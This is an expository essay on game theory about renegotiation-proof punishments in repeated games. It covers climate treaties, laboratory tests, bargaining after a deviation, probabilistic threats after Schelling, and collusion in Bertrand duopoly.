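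A norm that countries keep their treaties helps less than one might expect. Barrett also analyses a single round in which any country may decline to sign, but signatories always keep their word and jointly decide whether to contribute. When b = d, the cap is the same. At c = 3, each of four signatories has a reason to sign, because if one stayed out, the other three would gain nothing by contributing and would stop. A fifth country does better outside, because the other four would still contribute without it.

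Barrett suggests looking for punishments other than withholding the shared benefit. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances restricts trade between its parties and countries that stay out. He credits the threat of those sanctions with deterring free riders, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no equivalent.

### Who has to agree to forgive?

The cap depends on a strict interpretation of renegotiation-proofness. By contrast, *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) proves that sufficiently patient countries can always sustain an efficient climate agreement in a WRP equilibrium, so a treaty can have both broad membership and deep cuts.

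Such a punishment is possible with Barrett's payoffs. Suppose ten countries have signed at c = 3, so that each gets 7. After a deviation, three of the others stop contributing for one period, while the deviator and the remaining six contribute. With seven contributions, each of the three punishers gets 7, the same as they would get by forgiving. The deviator gets 4 instead of 7. This loss of 3 is enough to deter deviation, which gains 2 (9 instead of 7), whenever δ is at least 2/3.

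The six bystanders also get only 4 and would rather forgive. Under the WRP definition this doesn't matter, because a punishment fails only if cancelling it would benefit everyone, and the three punishers have nothing to gain. Barrett considers partial punishments of this kind in an appendix and rejects them, because he requires every country other than the deviator to want the punishment. He also shows that allowing these countries to compensate one another doesn't change the cap. In the example, the nine countries get 45 in total if they punish and 63 if they forgive, so the six could easily pay the three to cancel the punishment.

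So the disagreement is ultimately about whether a few countries can keep a punishment going against the wishes of the rest. Barrett's pessimism about large treaties seems right if the other countries can pay those few to stop. Large treaties look much more feasible if the others can't do this, or if the treaty assigns the punishing to particular members and nobody can renegotiate the punishment without them.

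### A laboratory test of the cap

Helland and Hovi tested two predictions of Barrett's model: that more people contribute when contributing costs more, and that the number of contributors doesn't depend on group size. They recruited 40 students at the University of Oslo. Twenty played in groups of five on the first day, and the other 20 played in groups of ten on the second.

In each round, every student received 6, 12 or 21 "schillings" and could keep them or contribute them all. Each contribution gave every member of the group 3 schillings, so b = d = 3 and the cost was the amount given up. A schilling was worth 0.3 Norwegian kroner, so a contribution cost roughly 25 to 90 US cents. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9. Games lasted from 1 to 48 rounds, with an average of 12.3.

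Taking discounting into account, Helland and Hovi predicted exactly three contributors at the low cost, five at the high cost and seven at the very high cost. But each student would rather be one of those who don't contribute, and nobody had told them who should. After several games, Helland and Hovi therefore explained the solution to the students, and in the later games they drew the predicted number of "signatories" at random. The percentages of decisions in which students contributed were:

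| Group size and cost | Predicted | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 6 schillings | 60 | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| 5 people, 12 schillings | 100 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| 10 people, 6 schillings | 30 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| 10 people, 12 schillings | 50 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 people, 21 schillings | 70 | 22.7 | 23.8 |

Contributions fell as the cost rose, the opposite of the first prediction. The second prediction also failed. At the low cost, before the explanation, groups of five averaged about two contributors and groups of ten about five. Explaining the solution hardly changed the pattern. Even in the games with appointed signatories, Helland and Hovi estimate that being a signatory raised the chance of contributing by at most 7 percentage points for a man in a large group facing the very high cost.

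This counts against the model as a forecast of what people do, but its implications for renegotiation are less clear. The students could see each other's past choices but could not otherwise communicate, so they could not propose forgiveness. Universal defection is also renegotiation-proof in this game, and low contributions at high cost are compatible with groups gradually moving towards it. The model's prediction also assumes that groups find the best agreement open to them.

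The students' motives also complicate the interpretation. Helland and Hovi had told them the experiment concerned climate cooperation. Those who said afterwards they had given weight to the climate contributed far more often, although nothing they did in the laboratory could affect it. Their preferences evidently differed from the payoffs on the screen. The effects of cost and group size remained when Helland and Hovi controlled for this motive.

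### Groups whose members deal in pairs

The outlook for groups is much better when members help one another individually. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study a community of n people in which each pair meets at random times. When two people meet, each chooses how much effort to make for the other. Effort benefits the partner more than it burdens the person who makes it. Everyone in the community sees everything that happens.

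Without renegotiation, the community could threaten to end all cooperation after a single deviation. This supports any effort level φ for which

c(φ) ≤ (n − 1) × (λ/r) × π(φ),

where c(φ) is the cost of the effort, π(φ) is its benefit to the partner minus that cost, λ is how often each pair meets, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is what a person saves by shirking once. The right side is the value of all their future cooperation with the other n − 1 members.

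The whole community would want to renegotiate out of such a collapse, so Ali and colleagues replace it with penance. At the next meeting, the deviator makes the usual effort while the partner makes none, and then everything returns to normal. Everyone else keeps cooperating throughout.

At the highest effort the community can sustain, the two sides of the condition are equal, so doing one unrewarded favour is as bad for the deviator as the end of all cooperation. If doing a favour at that level lowers the deviator's payoff by 10, future cooperation with everybody is also worth 10 to the deviator, and one free favour cancels that entire value. The community can therefore sustain the same effort as it could without renegotiation. The partner who receives the free favour gains and only the deviator loses, so, unlike among the ten countries, there is no majority of bystanders whom the punishment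 hurts.

Barrett's countries can't do this because their contributions benefit everyone. A country can punish only by withholding its contribution, which hurts the other punishers as well as the deviator. The larger the treaty, the more they lose by suspending it. In the community, by contrast, a favour goes to one person, so one partner can take the deviator's effort without disturbing any other relationship. Barrett says that his model doesn't suit problems such as trade agreements, because it assumes that no country can be excluded from the benefit.

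In an earlier study of favours between pairs, Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) found that only certain networks of relationships can sustain favours when people can renegotiate. In their model, favours have a fixed size, and a relationship ends automatically when one side refuses a favour. Ali and colleagues instead let people repair the relationship and adjust how much they do for each other, which makes penance possible.

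The result for the community requires everyone to know who cheated. If only the two people at a meeting see what happens there, the cheat's next partner may not know that penance is due. The usual substitute is contagion, in which anyone who meets a cheat starts shirking with everybody, until cooperation collapses throughout the community. But two people who both know that the collapse has begun could secretly agree to keep helping each other.

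Ali and colleagues therefore look for plans that no pair would want to abandon in this way. In their plan, a person who has met a cheat shirks once with each partner. The pair then cooperate at the level they could sustain on their own, with penance for whichever of them shirked first. This threat is milder than contagion and supports less effort, but the gap shrinks as the community grows, and in the limit the two plans support almost the same effort. In a large community, news of cheating spreads quickly and a cheat stands to lose the fuller cooperation of many partners, which matters more than the small amount of cooperation each pair can restore.

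## What deal do the two sides reach after a deviation?

Farrell and Maskin assume that players abandon a punishment whenever another credible plan is better for both. They don't describe who proposes the new plan or what happens if the other player rejects it. This leaves open which deal the players reach, because many deals would be better for both than a harsh punishment, and some of them would still leave the deviator worse off than if they had not deviated.

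The author's own calculation from the running prisoner's dilemma shows where the line falls. A deviator gets 3 today and then some average payoff w from the deal that the two sides reach. Complying gives 2. Deviating therefore doesn't pay if

3(1 − δ) + δw ≤ 2, or w ≤ (3δ − 1)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, the deal deters deviation only if it gives the deviator no more than 1.89. Going straight back to cooperation would give each player 2, which is too much for the deviator. One period of penance would deter deviation, since it gives the deviator 1.7 and the punisher 2.1. Both players would far prefer either deal to the 0 they each get under grim trigger.

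The terms don't have to be harsh. If the players can pay each other, a single payment of about 1.11 in the next period, followed by cooperation, brings the deviator down to the threshold. The deviation reduced the other player's payoff by 3, so a payment can deter deviation without fully compensating the other player.

But a deviator has no reason to offer even this much without some pressure. Suppose both players have equal bargaining power and defect until they agree. Each would then lose the same amount from a deadlock, so they will presumably settle on 2 each. The deviator gets worse terms only if something weakens their bargaining position.

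### Making it risky to propose forgiveness

*Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) adds a negotiation stage to the end of each period. With some probability, a randomly chosen player may propose a new plan for the rest of the game, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other accepts, the players follow the new plan from the next period. After a rejection, what they do next may depend on who made the proposal and what it was.

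In one example, Ann and Bob are stuck in an equilibrium that gives them 0.5 each. Ann could propose cooperation, which would give them 1 each, but if a refusal leads to play that gives Bob 2 and Ann 0, Bob will refuse. Ann foresees this and makes no proposal, and a matching threat deters Bob from making one. They can't escape by proposing to abolish the rule that rewards refusals, because the other player can gain by refusing that proposal too.

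Rewarding a player for refusing to renegotiate can protect a punishment that hurts both players, but the reward is limited. Suppose Ann proposes Bob's favourite among the feasible outcomes that give each player at least as much as the other could hold them to. Nothing that follows a refusal can be better for Bob, so Ann can secure roughly her own payoff in that outcome, provided she has frequent chances to propose. Safronov and Strulovici prove that this is essentially the only restriction for patient players. Any feasible payoffs are sustainable if each player gets more than they would in the other's favourite outcome.

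In the running prisoner's dilemma, player 2's favourite outcome of this kind gives player 2 about 2.67 and player 1 nothing. The restriction therefore has no effect, and a mutual punishment that leaves both players barely above 0 can survive. If one player offered to go back to 2 each, the other would refuse, because refusing could bring them as much as 2.67. In an earlier version of the paper, Safronov and Strulovici state the general result that renegotiation has no effect on what patient players can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma.

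Renegotiation matters more when the players' interests are closer together. Suppose each player can hold the other's payoff to 0, but each player's favourite outcome gives the other 1. If an average of two chances to propose arise every 1/(1 − δ) periods, no equilibrium of this kind gives a patient player less than 0.5. With eight chances, the lower bound is 0.8. In a pure coordination game, where one outcome is best for both players, neither can gain by refusing it, and only that outcome remains when proposals are very frequent.

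The same mechanism can protect an arrangement that serves neither player. Safronov and Strulovici mention traditions that persist because people who suggest dropping them appear disrespectful and lose status, while those who defend them gain it. Baliga and Evans found that fines help players punish without waste, but in Safronov and Strulovici's model players can also fine anyone who proposes an improvement and give the money to the person who refuses it. Adding payments to a pure coordination game therefore makes very inefficient outcomes sustainable.

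### What happens if the talks fail

David Miller and Joel Watson are more restrictive about what may follow a refusal. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (2023), they prove that all the old equilibrium payoffs survive if players are only required to honour every self-enforcing agreement they make, because the players can still reward a refusal and punish the proposer.

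Their remedy is an assumption called no-fault disagreement, which says that if talks fail, the players' next actions can't depend on who made the offer or what it was. Those actions can still depend on what the players did in earlier periods, including who deviated. The players can also pay each other, and they keep to credible agreements, such as an agreement to switch to another part of their current plan.

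Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, call the result a contractual equilibrium. The players always agree on the plan with the highest total payoff available to them. They then divide the gain from agreeing according to their bargaining power, which in the model is each player's chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The plan for failed talks is a threat they never carry out, but it determines how much each gets from the agreement. Miller and Watson find that players generally can't sustain good play under agreement unless they would play badly under disagreement.

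In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and equal bargaining power, their method gives a deal in which both players cooperate immediately and the deviator makes payments to the punisher worth 1 per period on average. If talks fail after a deviation, the deviator cooperates for one period while the punisher defects, and then they negotiate again. A deviator who goes along with this gets slightly better terms next time than one who refuses, which makes it worth cooperating alone. Counting the future, failed talks are worth 0.9 to the deviator and 2.9 to the punisher, a total of 3.8, while agreement is worth a total of 4. The players split the difference of 0.2 equally, so the deviator ends up with 1 and the punisher with 3.

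The deviator gets 1, far below the threshold of 1.89, so this deal deters deviation. It also wastes nothing, because both players cooperate as soon as they settle.

A deviator with more bargaining power gets better terms. With three quarters of the power, the deviator would get 1.5 instead of 1. But the same player would also get better terms after complying. In this game, the best and worst deals open to a player always differ by 2, so bargaining power doesn't change how much a player can lose by deviating.

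Cooperation is harder to sustain when a lone cooperator loses a lot. In an early draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives 0 and the players have equal bargaining power. Patient players can sustain cooperation only if a lone defector gains more than the lone cooperator loses. The running example meets this condition, since a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

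Suppose the lone cooperator got −4 instead. If talks failed, a period in which the deviator cooperated alone would give the players a total of −1, which is worse than mutual defection. The deviator would agree to cooperate alone only in return for much better terms later. The deviator would also get half the gain from avoiding that period, for a total of 2.5 from the talks. That is more than the 2 the deviator would get if failed talks led to mutual defection, so this threat can't serve as a punishment. No other threat works either, so the players defect forever, however patient they are.

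Without payments, one period of penance would still sustain cooperation in this altered game at δ = 0.9. Once the deviator can pay to skip the penance, the two sides will strike a deal. The deviator then has less to fear from being the only one to defect, so the threat behind the deal fails and cooperation can break down.

In some markets, a threat can deter deviation even if it is only slightly worse for the deviator than for the other side. Miller and Watson's *Supplement to “A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining”* (2013) proves that patient firms in a symmetric Cournot duopoly can collude fully. In the duopoly from the last section, where the firms can earn a total of 1, suppose that failed talks lead firm 2 to produce 1 unit and firm 1, the deviator, to produce its best response of half a unit. Firm 1 then earns 0.25 and firm 2 earns 0.5. With equal bargaining power,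 they agree to collude and split the extra 0.25 equally, so firm 1 earns 0.375 per period and firm 2 earns 0.625. Deviating from an equal split earns firm 1 an extra 0.0625 once, which is less than a patient firm loses from the worse terms that follow.

### When bargaining power ruins the incentive

Renegotiation can also undermine rewards. Miller and Watson's early draft includes a game in which a worker chooses between high and low effort, and no court enforces the worker's pay. Suppose high effort costs the worker 1 and brings the employer 3. If talks fail after the worker has done well, the worker makes no effort that period, and the employer loses the 3. The employer will pay to avoid this, but the worker's bargaining power limits how much. A worker with a share π of the bargaining power can get at most 2π per period after good work, and gets 0 after shirking.

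A worker with no bargaining power gets 0 whether or not they work, so they have no reason to work, however patient both sides are. The employer would like to promise a bonus but would negotiate its way out of paying when the bonus came due. At δ = 0.9, the worker needs only about 6% of the bargaining power to make high effort worthwhile. The employer can therefore gain by having less bargaining power.

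Miller and Watson's *Supplement* proves that, for any two-player game in their framework, giving all the power to one of the players produces a total payoff at least as high as any more even division of power. Which player should have the power depends on the game. In the example above, it is the worker.

### A promise from someone who has cheated

All these deals require the players to believe each other's promises. Rabin (1991), in *Reneging and Renegotiation*, assumes instead that if a player cheats early in a game and then promises to stop, the other player will probably not believe the promise.

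In the running example, distrust would make grim trigger more credible. If the other player expects the deviator to defect again, that player expects to get −1 by returning to cooperation, and so keeps defecting. Both would gain from forgiveness, but the deviator can't make a believable offer. In the abstract of *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Rabin reports that in some games distrust allows much more cooperation than the theories of Farrell and Maskin and of Bernheim and Ray do.

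He also reports that in other games distrust rules out efficient equilibria, even as δ approaches 1. Distrust could do harm because a punisher who still doubts the deviator after penance will not return to cooperation, and a deviator with no way to regain trust has little reason to accept penance. So distrust supports threats to end cooperation but weakens punishments meant to restore it.

Rabin's assumption conflicts with Farrell and Maskin's view that one act of cheating shouldn't change what players believe they can sustain. Their view is more natural if everyone already knows each player's motives, because the deviation reveals nothing new. Rabin's assumption seems more realistic if players are unsure what kind of partner they have.

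### How soon the players can start again

Even a deal on equal terms can leave deterrence intact if the players reach it late enough. In Goldlücke and Kranz's *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, the players have some probability of negotiating afresh in each period, and when they do, they disregard their earlier informal agreements. At one extreme of the model, the original plan and its punishments stay in force. At the other, the players face a hold-up problem, in which they hesitate to invest in the relationship because the other side can renegotiate the terms afterwards.

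Safronov and Strulovici find a similar danger. If the chance to negotiate in each period stays the same as players become more patient, punishments may be too short to deter deviations. The two also construct a game in which no arrangement survives frequent proposals, because players would cut short the harsh punishments that support cooperation and would both accept a proposal to leave the bad equilibrium.

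*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes more recent work with Strulovici, in which the players make punishments as short as they can while still sustaining cooperation. Whenever they get the chance to renegotiate, they agree on efficient cooperation. Safronov's example is a cartel that punishes undercutting with a price war. Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit, a firm that undercuts takes all of it for one period, and neither firm earns anything during the war. At δ = 0.9, a one-period war deters only a firm with at least 53% of the profit, and the two firms can't both have that much. A two-period war lowers the requirement to 37%, so the firms can share the profit equally.

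An easy return to normal relations can also tempt the punisher to give in. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, study bodies that decide by consensus, such as the meetings of countries that govern Antarctica. A proposal passes unless a member vetoes it. In one of their models, two members take turns making modest or demanding proposals. Each is supposed to let the other's demanding proposals pass in normal times, though a veto would bring an immediate gain of 0.15, and to veto them during a punishment. But if a proposal passes during the punishment, normal relations resume with probability 0.65.

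They find that, with a discount factor of 0.9 per round, this rule is subgame perfect only if the chance of another round is between 2/9 and about 0.343. Such a relationship lasts only about 1.3 to 1.5 rounds on average. If the chance is higher, a member who is supposed to veto does better to let the proposal pass and hope that normal relations resume. A longer future therefore makes the veto threat non-credible, whereas in many repeated games it makes threats more credible. The threat fails without joint renegotiation, because giving way is in the punisher's own interest.

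A one-sided punishment solves the problem. During the punishment, one member keeps making demanding proposals and vetoes the other's, while the other makes modest proposals and gives way. Van Elteren and Kleshnina find that this rule works when the chance of another round is above about 0.338. The member who holds the threat loses nothing by carrying it out, just as the punisher loses nothing under penance.

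The freedom to adjust a proposal can also undo a threat. In another of their models, members can make proposals of any strength from 0 to 1. The proposer gains that amount if the proposal passes, and the other member loses the same amount, or loses 0.5 by vetoing it. At δ = 0.8, the threat to pass only empty proposals after a veto would get proposals of strength up to 0.9 accepted. But once the punishment starts, the proposer would rather propose something of strength 0.5 or less, which the other member won't veto. The threat holds if members can choose only between the original demand and an empty proposal.

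Van Elteren and Kleshnina also trained pairs of simulated learners to play the game with modest and demanding proposals. When the chance of another round was 23/24, the learners agreed in 95% of the final rounds. But only 0.3% of pairs learned rules from which neither learner could gain by departing in any situation, including punishments they rarely experienced. Learners that started with higher expectations agreed only about 77% of the time, but between 38% and 39% of those pairs learned such rules. A long record of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the parties would carry out their threats.

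### Which assumptions make renegotiation harmful?

The most important assumption is what the players expect to happen if talks fail. If they expect mutual defection no matter who deviated, players with equal bargaining power will forgive on equal terms, and the threat of punishment will not deter deviation. If they expect play that favours the injured side, they can forgive immediately and still deter deviation, but only if they agree on who deviated. When each side blames the other, both may expect favourable terms, and none of these models covers how they would settle.

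Miller and Watson's account seems better suited to two parties who can talk in private. Safronov and Strulovici's mechanism requires that a player who proposes peace ends up worse off than if they had kept silent, even though the proposal would have helped both sides. That is plausible where an offer to compromise looks like weakness or disloyalty, but less so where the two sides can explore a deal without anyone treating the attempt as an offence.

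Payments help when they let a deviator compensate the other side without disrupting cooperation. But they do harm if they let the deviator buy a way out of the only punishment that works, as in the prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates alone loses 4. If the players have nothing like penance, and every available punishment hurts both sides about equally, deterrence depends on distrust, a delay before the players can talk, or a norm against offering peace.

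## What happens to a punishment threatened only with some probability?

Some punishments are much larger than necessary, and the players have no smaller one available. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a deviator gains 1 once but loses 2 in every later period under grim trigger. The players can shrink the threat by making it uncertain. After a deviation, they draw lots and end cooperation for good only if they draw "punish".

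In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains why someone might prefer the smaller threat. A threat that works does the threatener no harm, however large it is, because nobody carries it out. But a threat can fail because the warning didn't get through, or because the threatener misjudged what the other side wanted.

In his example, the threatener gets 1 if the other side complies, 0 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, and −Y if it is punished. The other side gets 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, and −X if it is punished. A punishment probability of 1/(1 + X) is enough to remove the gain from defiance, so if X = 9, a 10% chance is enough. If Y = 50 and one threat in ten fails however likely the punishment, threatening certain punishment gives the threatener an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, which is worse than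 making no threat. Threatening a 10% chance of punishment gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.4.

Schelling therefore advises choosing the smallest probability that deters. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) give the same advice in their analysis of the Cuban missile crisis. But if the two sides might forgive, a threat set at that minimum is the easiest to undermine.

### The effective probability

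Let p be the announced probability, the stated chance that a deviation will end cooperation for good. By the author's own calculation for the running example, deviating doesn't pay if

3(1 − δ) + δ × 2(1 − p) ≤ 2, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The minimum probability is about 5.6% at δ = 0.9 and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99, because patient players have so much to lose that even a small risk of punishment is enough to deter them.

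Now suppose that the two sides sometimes agree to cancel a punishment that is due. Call the chance of this the forgiveness rate, r. The chance that a deviation really ends cooperation is then the effective probability, p(1 − r), and the threat deters only if

p(1 − r) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The highest forgiveness rates at which each threat still deters, at δ = 0.9, are:

| Announced probability | Highest forgiveness rate |
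|---|---|
| 5.6% (the minimum) | 0% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 94% |

A punishment threatened with the minimum probability needed to deter fails if there is any chance of forgiveness, while one threatened with certainty still deters when the players forgive nine times in ten. If they always forgive, as Farrell and Maskin's players would, no announced probability deters. Players may forgive only some of the time because they may not get a chance to talk, or may talk and fail to agree. Deterrence depends on the deviator's own estimate of r, because the deviator acts before anyone knows whether forgiveness will follow.

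A threatener who knows r can offset it by announcing a higher probability, without adding risk. If the players forgive half of all punishments, announcing 11.1% exposes them to the same 5.6% risk as announcing 5.6% when nobody forgives. But r is hard to guess. If the players forgive 60% of punishments instead, the effective probability falls to 4.4% and the threat fails. If they never forgive, they run twice the risk needed.

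The formula also assumes a single chance to forgive. In a permanent breakdown, the players get a new chance every period and need to succeed only once. If they have a 10% chance of making peace at the start of each period of breakdown, a similar calculation puts the minimum announced probability at 11.7%, compared with 6.2% if they have only one such chance. Even a punishment threatened with certainty fails once the chance of peace exceeds about 63% per period.

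Uncertain punishment makes forgiveness hard for outsiders to detect. If the players have announced that they will always punish, one unpunished deviation shows that they forgave it. If they have announced a 5.6% chance of punishment and never forgive, there is still a 56% chance that ten deviations in a row go unpunished. Someone who sees only whether cooperation continued can't easily tell whether the players forgave a deviation or chance spared the deviator. This protects the threat's credibility after the players forgive, but it also means they can stop carrying out the threat without outsiders noticing.

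### Forgiving before the draw and after it

The players can cancel the punishment before or after they draw lots. Before the draw, a lottery with a 5.6% chance of punishment is worth 1.89 to each of them and cancelling it is worth 2, so both would like to cancel. If the draw comes up "punish", each gets 0 from punishing and 2 from forgiving, so the gain from forgiving is 18 times as large as it was before the draw. If proposing to cancel takes effort or is embarrassing, they may let a lottery with a small chance of punishment go ahead and still be unwilling to carry out the punishment.

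If a is the chance that they cancel the draw and b the chance that they cancel its result, a punishment threatened with probability p is carried out with probability p(1 − a)(1 − b). If a and b were both one half, three quarters of the punishments would be cancelled.

Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, ask whether the parties to a contract would renegotiate a lottery away. They imagine a mechanical draw that happens instantly, leaving no time to cancel it, so a is zero. But the parties can still renegotiate the result, and Maskin and Moore assume that they always reach an efficient outcome. Under that assumption, a lottery over permanent breakdown would be useless even if the draw is instant.

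A lottery can punish parties who dislike risk even when every possible outcome is efficient. No outcome gives both sides a reason to change it, and by the time they can renegotiate, they have already faced the uncertainty that makes them worse off.

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) shows that such a punishment can work even if the parties have time to cancel the draw. In its scheme, a party who makes a false accusation owes the other a fine of random size. Suppose the fine averages 100, and facing the risk is as bad for each side as losing another 100. The lottery is then worth nothing to the recipient and costs the accuser the equivalent of 200. Both would gain by replacing it with a fixed payment between 0 and 200. If they split the gain equally, the accuser pays 100. A larger and riskier fine would lead to a larger settlement. Even after renegotiation,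 the accuser is worse off than without the accusation.

This works because the fine moves money from one side to the other. Cancelling the lottery removes the risk but gives the accuser no reason to expect full forgiveness. If the lottery were instead over permanent breakdown, two players with equal bargaining power would presumably cancel it on equal terms and get 2 each.

In employment, there is often a long gap between the work and the results that determine pay. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, start from a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which an employer can't see how hard a worker tries, and so pays more when results are good. Results depend partly on luck, so the worker's pay is a lottery with better odds for those who work hard. Once the work is done but before the results are in, a worker who dislikes risk would accept a lower but fixed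 wage, and the employer would gladly offer one. But a worker sure of getting a fixed wage has no reason to work hard. In Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium, the worker sometimes shirks.

Attar and colleagues solve the problem with a second lottery. When the employer proposes new terms, the worker privately reports the proposal to a mediating mechanism. A coin toss determines whether the mechanism improves or worsens the worker's existing terms, and only the worker learns the result. If the terms improve, the worker rejects the proposal and keeps the improved terms at the employer's expense, and if they worsen, the worker accepts the proposal. The employer can't tell whether the worker has reported the proposal, and loses on average by making it. In equilibrium, the employer never tries to renegotiate, and the worker works as hard as if renegotiation were impossible.

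### A risk that runs while the two sides argue

In Schelling's best-known kind of threat, "the threat that leaves something to chance", the danger is already present during the dispute. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. The threat becomes much more persuasive if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over. Schelling thinks a limited war between nuclear powers works the same way, because neither side would choose all-out war but neither can be sure that a limited war won't become one.

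Threatening to rock a boat that both people are in leaves less room for forgiveness than a random draw followed by a separate punishment. If the boat tips over, the punishment has already happened, so it can't be forgiven after the outcome is known. Before that, the two can agree to stop the rocking, but they can't undo the risk they ran while they were arguing.

The threat is therefore weaker when disputes settle faster. Suppose that in the running example a deviation starts a dispute with a 1% daily risk of permanent breakdown, and that cooperation otherwise continues. A six-day dispute carries a total risk of 5.9%, which is just enough to deter deviation at δ = 0.9, but a five-day dispute carries only 4.9%, which is too little. Players who expect to settle immediately face no risk, so even this kind of threat deters them only if they expect settlement to take some time.

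Schelling's ideal device is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't stop it until the other side has met the owner's demands. If the owner could switch it off, the other side might hold out in the hope that the owner's nerve would fail. The daily risk has to be small, however, because the box might go off before the other side has had time to comply.

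Schelling also argues that getting through such a crisis unharmed doesn't discredit the threat. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. But if the draw calls for punishment and both sides cancel it, that is direct evidence that they might do the same next time.

A probabilistic threat still requires someone to be willing to create the risk. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* analyses a defender deciding whether to respond to a challenge with conventional forces. A higher risk of nuclear war helps deterrence by making fighting worse for the challenger, but it also makes fighting worse for the defender, who then needs stronger conventional forces to be willing to escalate at all. Making a risk hard to stop prevents the two sides from forgiving later, but it also makes them less willing to create the risk.

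### Drawing lots for penance

The players can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing lots for a punishment that the punisher wants to carry out. After a deviation, for example, the draw could decide between returning straight to cooperation and one period of penance. This makes the penalty lighter on average for someone who deviated by accident.

Penance costs the deviator 3 in the next period, and deviating gains 1 today. By the author's own calculation, the lottery deters if 3δp ≥ 1, or

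p ≥ 1/(3δ),

which is about 37% at δ = 0.9. The same condition makes a deviator willing to accept the penance, if refusing it leads to another draw.

The deviator would like to cancel the punishment both before the draw and after it comes up "punish", but the punisher would refuse. At p = 37%, the punisher averages 2.04 before the draw and 2.1 after that result, compared with 2 from forgiving. The plan is WRP, and it is also SRP because no feasible outcome would be better for both players at any point.

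The minimum probability of 37% is nearly seven times the minimum for permanent breakdown, but only because one period of penance is so mild. Two periods would lower it to 19%, and ten would lower it to 5.7%, almost the same as for breakdown, provided that a deviator who refuses has to start all ten again. Eleven periods would be too many, because the deviator would do better to refuse for ever. In this game, then, patient players can deter deviation with a small probability of punishment, without using a punishment that both would want to cancel.

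The players must instead worry about cheating on the draw. If the punisher drew lots in private, they would gain by always announcing "punish". Every deviation would then lead to penance, which would still deter deviation but would defeat the purpose of the lottery. If the deviator drew in private, they would always announce "spared", and nothing would deter deviation. The punisher's gain from a false announcement also grows with the length of the penance, from 1 for one period to about 6.5 for ten. If the punishment were permanent breakdown rather than penance, both players would want to announce "spared".

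The players therefore need a draw that both can check. They could agree that 38 of the hundred possible two-digit endings mean penance, then each write down a number from 1 to 100 at the same time and look at the last two digits of the sum. As long as one player chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. This would not work for a lottery over breakdown, because there both players want the same result.

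Farrell and Maskin allow for this kind of checking by assuming that each player can see afterwards how the other randomized. They say the assumption isn't strictly necessary, but Safronov and Strulovici's game, described earlier, shows how much can depend on it.

### Firms that must punish at random

In Farrell and Maskin's Bertrand duopoly, where customers buy from the cheaper firm, randomness makes punishment possible. The product costs nothing to make, and a firm that serves the whole market at price x sells 2 − x units and earns x(2 − x). The most it can earn is 1, at a price of 1.

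Suppose firm 2 punishes firm 1 by setting a predictable price that earns firm 2 at least its agreed profit. Firm 1 could undercut that price slightly and earn almost as much as firm 2 would have, so the punishment hurts firm 1 only if firm 1's agreed profit is larger than firm 2's. Punishing firm 2 in the same way works only if firm 2's agreed profit is larger than firm 1's. These conditions can't both hold, so predictable prices can't support any agreement in which the firms make a profit.

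Firm 2 can do better by choosing its price at random. To hold firm 1 to an average profit of k, it draws its price so that firm 1 has a k/(x(2 − x)) chance of undercutting it with any price x below 1. Firm 1 earns x(2 − x) if it succeeds, so it averages k whichever price it tries. Farrell and Maskin calculate that firm 2 earns an average of k(1 − ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm, if firm 1 accepts its punishment and prices itself out of the market.

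For two firms sharing the full profit of 1, the limiting case is k ≈ 0.318. Firm 2 then charges between 0.17 and 1, and charges exactly 1 about 32% of the time. If firm 1 charges 0.5, it has a 42% chance of earning 0.75, for an average of 0.318. Firm 2 averages 0.682, the same as it would get from an agreement that gave 0.318 to firm 1. If firm 1's agreed share were any smaller, a punishment harsh enough to hurt firm 1 would leave firm 2 with less than it could get by forgiving.

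Each firm must therefore have more than about 31.8% of the collusive profit. The corresponding limit in the Cournot duopoly was 1/9. An equal split of the Bertrand profit is well above the 31.8% minimum. The punisher could hold the deviator to as little as 0.19 and still earn its own agreed 0.5.

The punisher, firm 2, again prefers one outcome of the draw. While firm 1, the deviator, stays out of the market, firm 2 earns 1 by charging 1 and less at any lower price, so it would like to charge 1 every time and claim that the draw produced that price. But if firm 1 expected a price of 1, it could charge slightly less and earn nearly the whole profit. The punishment works only if firm 1 can check how firm 2 chose its price, which real competitors rarely can.

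Real prices, however, move in discrete steps, which removes much of the need for randomness. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, show that when firms choose from a discrete set of prices, the WRP condition doesn't rule out any relevant subgame-perfect outcome. An example with prices in hundredths suggests why. Suppose the firms have agreed to earn 0.5 each. By charging 0.30 and serving the whole market, the punisher earns 0.51, slightly more than the agreed profit. If the deviator resists, the most it can earn is 0.496, by undercutting to 0.29, so it can't quite recover the agreed profit. Predictable prices are enough in this case, although δ would have to be about 0.996 or more for the punishment to work.

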